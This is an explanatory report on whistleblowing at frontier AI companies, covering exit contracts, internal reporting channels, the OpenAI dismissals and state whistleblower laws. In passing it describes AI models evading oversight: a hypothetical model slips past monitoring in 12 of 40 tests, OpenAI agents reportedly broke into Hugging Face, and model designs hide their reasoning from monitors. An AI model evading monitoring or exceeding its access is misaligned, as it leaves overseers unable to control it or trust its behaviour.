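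The longer an employee stays, the less unvested equity she gives up by leaving and the more vested equity the company can threaten. In the worked grant, after the share price has tripled, each month of work earns $300,000 of shares. If she leaves at month 12, she gives up $10.8 million of unvested shares and has $3.6 million of vested shares that the company could threaten. If she leaves at month 36 at the same share price, she gives up only $3.6 million but has $10.8 million of vested shares at stake. An employee who waits for her shares to vest so that she doesn't lose them by leaving therefore has more to lose from a threat to vested equity. Such a threat is most powerful against long-serving staff, who usually know the most about the company.

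Kokotajlo soon used the freedom to speak that he had kept. In June, he told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there" (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). The remark contains no technical secret, but it would have broken the promise in the exit papers. In August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

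### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working for a frontier developer. Four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company had released most former employees from their promises.

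The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They thought ordinary whistleblower protections were of little use, because these focus on illegal acts and no law yet covered many of the risks. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested pay;
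- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. Under it, an employee could publish confidential information without punishment once she had tried an adequate anonymous process and it had failed. If the company had no such process, she could go to the public straight away. A company can fairly object that she would decide whether the process was adequate, and that she might be wrong. A published detail that helps a rival or an attacker can't be taken back. But if the company decides, it is judging complaints against itself. The independent organisation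 in the second principle is meant to solve this, so a company that accepts the second principle has much less to fear from the fourth.

OpenAI responded by citing an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder noted that Altman himself sat on the committee; he left it that September. Such a hotline meets only part of the second principle, because employees can't easily verify that it is anonymous and their reports don't go to a regulator. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

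A month later, after questions on the online forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote there that some of the company's standard severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and that it was removing them. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against people raising safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. This met much of the first principle, but none of the companies seems to have adopted all four.

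### The complaint to the SEC

While the letter asked for new promises, other OpenAI whistleblowers argued that the existing agreements were illegal. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower awards. The SEC pays these awards out of large penalties, and they can be the only compensation for someone whose report ends her career.

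OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to immediately approve an investigation into the company's old agreements and review its efforts to fix them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, received a copy of the request. He told the press that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) raised the same concern about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements in a letter to Altman on 1 August. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement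 terms.

No outcome of the complaint had become public by late 2026. The SEC generally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and closed the matter, or never opened a case.

The whistleblowers had a plausible legal argument, if their description of the agreements was accurate. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses promise not to discuss its internal investigations without permission, even though the SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. On that precedent, OpenAI couldn't have defended itself by showing that it never carried out a threat. Being privately held wouldn't have helped OpenAI either. In 2023, Monolith Resources,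 also privately held, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower awards, though fines of this size are trivial for a frontier developer.

### What courts and agencies won't enforce

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law, such as a report that a company has lied to investors about its safety testing. It doesn't let an employee give the same information to a newspaper.

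American labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. In 2025, the board's general counsel withdrew guidance based on the ruling, and a later board can overturn the ruling itself. The law doesn't protect supervisors, who probably include many heads of safety teams. A joint complaint about punishing hours before a launch fits the law well, but a warning that the model could endanger the public may have too little to do with working conditions to be protected.

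California limits these terms further. A separation agreement can't stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and employers can't forbid staff to discuss working conditions. The state's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. In 2018, a California appeals court struck down a clause against recruiting former colleagues, and in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) another refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement so broad that it effectively barred a man from working in his field. Still, an ordinary confidentiality agreement is enforceable in California, and most of what frightens AI researchers isn't unlawful.

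The law protects trade secrets even without a contract. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Examples include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and unpublished training methods. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law, but this exception doesn't cover posts on social media.

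A confidentiality agreement can also cover information that isn't a trade secret, such as the date of a delayed launch. The company can punish a current employee for revealing it without suing. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

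A clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports that American workers surveyed about non-competes were about as likely to cite one as a reason for turning down a rival's offer in states that don't enforce such clauses as in states that do. Many didn't know the law. AI researchers can afford better legal advice, but they face richer opponents, and a researcher who expects to win a lawsuit may still not want to fight one for two years.

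### Terms in force in 2026

Employees can easily overlook a clause in what they sign, as Google DeepMind's British staff found in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids employers to punish people for making. In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), Kirsch says such contracts left staff scared to speak about AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had formally raised the clause in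 September and nothing changed. After Liguori's interview, current staff checked their own contracts, and some found the same words.

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google then said that its terms for new staff no longer included the part that applies after employment. Existing contracts didn't change, and employees quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* want those amended too. They have good reason, because future managers could abandon or reinterpret an executive's statement more easily than an amended contract.

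Google's concession also covers only criticism made after someone has left. It does not help a researcher, even a new hire, who wants to criticise Google publicly and keep her job, so it gives her a reason to leave rather than speak out while employed. Google says it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation, but an internal complaint does not warn the public.

British law overrides part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain problems, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A general complaint that managers don't care about safety may contain too little information to qualify.

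The main public evidence of exit terms is still OpenAI's 2024 commitments for OpenAI and McCandlish's statement for Anthropic. Neither replaces the wording of an individual contract, which may predate the promise or contain a negotiated exception. Much less is public about the terms at Meta and xAI. An employee at any of these companies can ask for copies of everything she has signed before she resigns, when the request is less likely to attract attention. If the company has promised not to enforce a clause, she can ask for a signed letter that releases her from it by name.

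### Three sentences

Suppose Ruth has resigned from a developer in California and is considering publishing one of these invented sentences:

- "I think the company's leaders care more about launching first than about launching safely."
- "The next model got past our monitoring in 12 of 40 tests."
- "The next model uses half the memory because groups of four layers share their stored results."

| | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause | Trade secret law |
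|---|---|---|---|
| **Opinion on the leaders** | Allowed, if it reveals nothing non-public | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **Unreleased test result** | Forbidden | Forbidden, because it reflects badly on the company | Arguable |
| **Model design** | Forbidden | Allowed, because it isn't criticism | Forbidden |

A non-solicitation clause, an arbitration agreement and a pure release of claims do not forbid any of the three sentences. The arbitration agreement would determine who hears the case if the company accused her of breaking another promise. If the company had already punished her for raising the test result internally, she might have given up her right to sue over that punishment by signing the release.

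If she signed no non-disparagement clause, or the company has released her from it, she can publish the opinion as long as she honestly holds it and it doesn't imply false facts. Publishing the design would probably be a serious breach and wouldn't warn anyone. The test result is the hardest case, because the public has the strongest interest in it and her contract forbids her to publish it. She could take it to a regulator in some circumstances, but she would have much less protection if she posted it online, even if everything in the post were true.

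She could instead publish a weaker statement: "I no longer trust the company's monitoring to catch a model that hides what it is doing." This reveals far less, though the company's lawyers could still argue that it discloses what the secret tests found. It is also much less persuasive, because the company can say she is wrong without publishing the result that would show who is right.

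## Raising the concern inside the company

While Ruth still works at the company, she can tell the people who decide what happens to the next model that it got past monitoring in 12 of 40 tests, and give them the full result. She couldn't publish that result after resigning. Reporting it internally doesn't break any promise of confidentiality, but it may show people who want to launch the model who is worried about it.

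### From the manager to the board

An employee would normally start with her manager. Many concerns should be resolved there, because the monitoring software may have had a bug or another team may have already fixed the problem. If her manager can't or won't help, she can take the concern to the safety team that runs the tests, or raise it at the meeting that reviews the launch. The safety team will probably understand it fastest, but it often reports to the same executives as the people who want to release the model.

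The next step is a formal report. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lets staff go to the company's Compliance team at any time, by name or through an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. The company's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview people. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days.

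If the employee's report raises an "AI safety concern", Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. Compliance can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but gives no deadline.

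Raising a concern inside the company is fairly sensible when the concern hasn't reached the people in charge. It helps much less when an employee thinks those people have all the information and are still taking a reckless risk. OpenAI can fairly reply that a compliance officer shouldn't overrule researchers on a technical question, and that people disagree about safety in good faith. But then the employee needs someone more senior who can overrule the researchers.

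How Ruth words the report can also matter. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, and it lists failure to comply with its safety framework as an example of a safety concern. If Ruth has good reason to believe that a manager knowingly skipped a required test, she can say so and ask for a misconduct investigation. She shouldn't allege intent just to get an investigation, since the policy protects reports based on reasonable belief and excludes claims the employee knows to be false.

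OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove that power. The board committee has more power than the advisory group. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Directors can also replace the chief executive, but they depend on others to tell them what is happening. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, outside lawyers investigated the affair. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the lawyers information. Anyone who came forward with evidence against Altman would have risked him finding out when he was already back in charge.

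### What five companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their whistleblowing policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described theirs mainly in answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table draws on the published policies, the 2026 index and the earlier company answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta's entry describes a process for AI risks that the company was still developing in mid-2026.

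| | Who receives a report | Can it be anonymous? | What reply does the company promise? | Who outside management may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Compliance | Yes, and the company can write back | Notice when a safety review ends, with no deadline | The board's safety committee, if Compliance passes it on |
| **Anthropic** | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework | Yes, through an outside service | No deadline | The board, in substantial cases |
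| **Google DeepMind** | Compliance, legal or HR staff, a board member or an outside party | Yes | An outcome within 90 days, by its 2025 answer | A board member or the outside party |
| **Meta** | A governance office, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | None published | Nobody named |
| **xAI** | A manager, HR or the legal department | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified | None | Nobody inside the company |

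Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an alert system for emergencies, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous line for breaches of its safety framework. The published policy covers only the anonymous line, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted to know how that policy fitted with Anthropic's others. Employees may have concerns that don't involve alleging a breach, such as Evan Hubinger's worry that the company has no plan for aligning systems far smarter than people. An employee who shares this worry can raise it in the general forum, but the published promise against retaliation may not cover them.

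At Meta, complaints about models would go to the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for building them. xAI's policy is weaker still. In 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that the policy explicitly covered only breaches of laws and regulations, which leaves out most of what worries AI researchers.

A secure service can hide an employee's name, but the contents of her report may still identify her. If only five people saw the result of 12 in 40, anyone who reads about it has five suspects, and perhaps only one of them has been complaining at meetings. Removing the numbers would protect Ruth better but make her report much easier to dismiss. She could wait until more colleagues have seen the result, if the launch date allows.

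The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from anonymity to training. Anthropic got 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The order of the top three means little. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, though according to its policy the Integrity Line offers this. A 10 on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, roughly level with Google.

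Google's score is harder to trust. Google got 9 for making clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can't block reports about safety. Three months later, Andreas Kirsch published the clause he had signed at Google DeepMind, which he said made no exception for protected disclosures. The institute also gave Google almost no points for reply deadlines in 2026, although the company had claimed a full set the year before. Graders who rely on a company's own answers can't easily tell whether its staff get what it describes.

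AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations and now had the most comprehensive published policy of any frontier developer. But it found no right of appeal, no clear independence from executives and no sign that an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. It also found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, though the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 10 on that item. This may be because OpenAI had told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy doesn't explain how.

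AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. As evidence of the danger, it cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't establish that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people start internally. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign for published policies, says that three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they will make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes are equally dangerous. Seeing an independent lawyer is still good advice, because a company's own lawyers represent the company rather than the employee.

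Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of how far staff at frontier developers trust these channels. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI has been running its own anonymous survey of employees at six companies, but people with a grievance may be more likely to answer it, and people who are very frightened may not answer at all. Until there are results, an employee learns more by asking colleagues what happened to the last person who used the channel.

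### Writing an objection that needs an answer

"I'm worried about the next model" is easy to acknowledge and forget. Ruth could instead write:

- what she observed: the model got past monitoring in 12 of 40 tests, run on a named date with a named version;
- which commitment is at issue: the company's safety framework requires monitoring that works before staff use the model widely (an invented rule);
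- what she wants: no wider internal use until the team has fixed the monitor and repeated the tests;
- when she needs an answer: by Thursday, because wider use starts on Monday.

She should also state the weaknesses of her evidence before someone else does. With only 40 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The tests may also have been unusually hard. If even an 18% failure rate would break the commitment, she can point out that the uncertainty is no reason to go ahead.

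A specific request makes it harder for managers to agree with her but do nothing. It also gives them a fair chance to show she is wrong, perhaps by pointing to a second monitor that caught all 12. If they refuse, she can ask who made the decision and what evidence would have changed it. Their answers will help her judge later whether staying does any good.

A record of the exchange protects an employee if she keeps it lawfully. The report should stay on the company's systems, which record its date and recipient. At home, she can keep a private note of when she reported, to whom and how they replied, leaving out the test result and any other secret. OpenAI's policy lists as misconduct both using communication channels the company hasn't approved and taking its documents outside its systems, unless the law protects taking them. An employee who forwards a file to her personal email to prove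 that she raised a concern may give her employer a lawful reason to dismiss her.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all safety researchers at OpenAI, did much of what a worried employee is supposed to do. Korbak and Balesni had led a widely read 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful this way. By summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

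Balesni campaigned against that change. He first shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, he and colleagues had written their own version, which asked companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

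Korbak's contact with outsiders was part of his job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct a limited inquiry, and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while a senior executive wanted to keep METR from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

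On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security investigators questioned several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

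Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's public explanation that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed that advanced models need to stay open to monitoring.

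All three dismissed researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. In an X post quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

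Wang, by contrast, says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. She also said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

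OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, whether all three did the same thing, or what the further breach of trust was. Investigators also questioned other people who apparently kept their jobs. This could mean that the evidence against the three was stronger, or that OpenAI was more willing to lose its critics. The disappearing messages don't show which is true. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they may well be, but using them also destroyed evidence that could have cleared him.

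### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning.

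The document he allegedly leaked was about future safety measures, and he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said a company representative told him that the security memo was a reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

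The second case, which didn't involve a leak, was that of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

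In all three cases, an employee objected to something, and the company later gave a different reason for firing them. We picked these cases because they look suspicious. Most people at OpenAI who argue about safety keep their jobs, and we don't hear about them. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so.

The evidence is also stronger in some cases than in others. Aschenbrenner says his employer told him that his memo had counted against him, which, if true, would be direct evidence of retaliation. Beiermeister's case depends mainly on timing and on whether the discrimination complaint was true. For the three researchers, the public evidence is their campaign, the leak inquiry and two conflicting accounts of what they did.

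### Why outsiders can't settle it

People who push for outside oversight talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so an honest leak inquiry and one that management used to get rid of critics would both reach them early. To tell which happened at OpenAI, we would need to know how it treated staff who used Signal with outside contacts in the same way but hadn't campaigned for anything. Probably only the company has that information.

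OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence too. Suppose an outsider initially thinks retaliation and a justified dismissal equally likely, and that a company would withhold the details in 95% of cases of retaliation and 80% of justified dismissals. Learning that the company has withheld them should raise the outsider's probability of retaliation only from 50% to 54%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54. On the same invented figures, a detailed explanation would lower it from 50% to 20%. Explaining would help the company much more than silence hurts it, so the company needs a good reason to stay silent.

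There are good reasons for a company not to explain publicly why it fired safety researchers. If the researchers did reveal a secret, describing it would reveal it again. Former employees also have some claim to privacy, and a public accusation can lead to a lawsuit. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi harshly criticizes the company's record but accepts that legal and ethical limits may stop it from defending itself. He also points out that OpenAI looked worse in 2024 because Aschenbrenner could say what he had been told.

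Safety is also an argument for secrecy. If a new design makes models more powerful and harder to monitor, publishing a description of it could lead every rival to copy it. After The Information's report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a similar worry about starting an industry-wide race. Safety researchers have long asked developers to guard their models better, as Aschenbrenner did in his memo. A company that took this advice would have to enforce its rules even against people whose motives it admired.

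None of this explains why the company couldn't give the researchers a written reason. It could also show its evidence to an independent reviewer whom both sides accept, and publish only the conclusion. That would tell the staff whether their colleagues had done something seriously wrong without revealing the secret.

Without such a finding, staff can become afraid whether or not OpenAI punished the three for their criticism. If it did, staff have reason to stop criticising. If the three instead broke an important rule, colleagues who don't know which rule may avoid everything the three were known for, including arguing about safety and talking to METR. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do either. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. The researchers may have added to the fear, since Wang warned everyone still at OpenAI that they could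 be next. If she is wrong about the company's motives, her warning may discourage people from speaking when they could have done so safely.

Even a small fear of dismissal can keep a well-paid employee from raising a concern. In the worked grant, the employee had $10.8 million of unvested shares at month 12, which she would lose whether she was dismissed or resigned. If she thinks an objection has a one in 1,000 chance of getting her dismissed, its expected cost is $10,800. After watching security escort three colleagues out, she might raise her estimate to one in 50, which brings the expected cost to $216,000. She might accept that cost to stop a catastrophe, but probably not to question one more test result.

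Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers asked the company to keep supporting open dialogue with outside safety organisations and to set out exactly how staff may work with those organisations. Such rules would be useful whether or not the dismissals were justified. Employees could check them before sending a message, and the company would find it harder to invent a breach afterwards.

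### Evaluators inside the companies

From autumn 2026, some staff could also take a concern to outside evaluators working inside their company. Anthropic announced that people from METR would get "employee-like access", with company hardware, desks and internal tools. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The three dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its public promise to embed outside evaluators permanently, and the company said it was finalising contracts.

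If the company lets staff share test results with an embedded evaluator, Ruth could tell a METR researcher working there about the 12 failures without going to a journalist or breaking her confidentiality agreement. The researcher could look at the logs or ask for a new test. Once METR had found the failures itself, its report wouldn't have to rely on her word or mention her. Her manager might still guess that she was the source, but he would have less evidence than if she had filed a complaint.

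Anthropic has told employees that they should share information with METR, except for certain categories. One is model architecture (a model's internal design), which the company considers too likely to leak. The exception is understandable, but it is awkward because Balesni's concern was about designs that could stop people from reading a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could presumably show METR that a model had become harder to monitor, but might not be allowed to explain why. She would have to raise the cause with her own managers.

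The companies also influence what evaluators can tell the public. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from the pilot that METR could otherwise have shared. Redactions don't necessarily change a conclusion. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had published an earlier assessment after a company review and noted that the review hadn't altered its conclusions or tone. But outside testers generally need OpenAI's permission to publish their findings before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

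Laws that protect reports to a government agency may not cover a conversation with staff at an evaluator such as METR, which is a private nonprofit. The companies' own promises vary. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google scores of 10 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while OpenAI got 0. OpenAI's score was harsh, because its policy clearly protects reports to regulators, although it contains no similar promise about reports to METR or Redwood.

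Before relying on an embedded evaluator, an employee should ask the company in writing what staff may share and through which channels. She should also ask the evaluator whether it can keep her name from the company and what it would do if executives ignored its findings. Korbak was his company's official contact with METR, but he says he still lost his job over how he had talked to it.

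## Reporting to a regulator or the public

If Ruth's managers ignore the 12 monitoring failures, she can report them outside the company. Legal protection for her job would then depend mainly on whether the company has broken a law. Most American whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct, but launching a model that sometimes gets past its monitors is usually legal. AI-company employees complained of this gap in *A Right to Warn* in 2024.

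In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example. They imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model might escape its test environment and warned a government body. They think it unclear whether current law would have protected the employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", but it covers only government employees.

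Legislators can extend legal protection to employees who warn about danger in two ways. They can protect such warnings whether or not anyone has broken a law, as New York has done, or they can make the dangerous conduct illegal, so that a warning about it counts as reporting a violation. The European Union has mostly done the second, and California has done some of both.

### California

The California Legislature passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

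These duties help whistleblowers because California's general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of law. She can report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over her or the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, not only a safety researcher, can therefore report that a large developer has ignored its own safety framework or misled the public about it.

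SB 53 also protects some warnings about danger when nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees". These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

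- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 refers to the size of the harm, not its probability. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people could qualify if a court considers 1% a material risk, but a certainty of killing 40 people could not. LawAI points out that a model could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the definition. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, however large. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the law offers little to a researcher who objects to lawful military work.

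Ruth is probably not a covered employee while she tunes a model's training, but she probably would be if she moved to the testing team. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify, and that a broad reading might include everyone in information security. A narrow reading would include only the team that handles catastrophic risks, and the courts may have to decide. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a written one each year that the employee acknowledges. An employee who receives the written notice, rather than just seeing a posted one, has some evidence that the company considers her covered.

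A covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although employees can report breaches of law there.

Ruth's 12 test failures probably don't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it leaves out tests designed to provoke such behaviour, which is presumably how Ruth's team found the failures. If the model did the same thing during ordinary work, the company might have to report it within 15 days. Any employee could then tell the authorities if the company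 failed to report it when required.

If the company punishes a covered employee for a protected report, she can sue, ask for a quick injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. If the judge thought there was a 60% chance of that, the company would meet the ordinary civil standard, but probably not this one. The company would also have to produce its evidence, which OpenAI has not done publicly for its October dismissals.

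The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is about what the employee in the example grant earned in shares every day at month 12. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 also improves on several companies' promises about internal reports. Large developers must let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law anonymously. They must also send those employees monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though not automatically with an officer or director accused in the report. Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee who sincerely makes a poorly supported report could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified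 and punished her.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, fits AI risk better than California's. Since 2022, it has protected current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths or appear on a list of qualifying disasters. The law protects an engineer in an AI company's New York office even if she doesn't work on safety.

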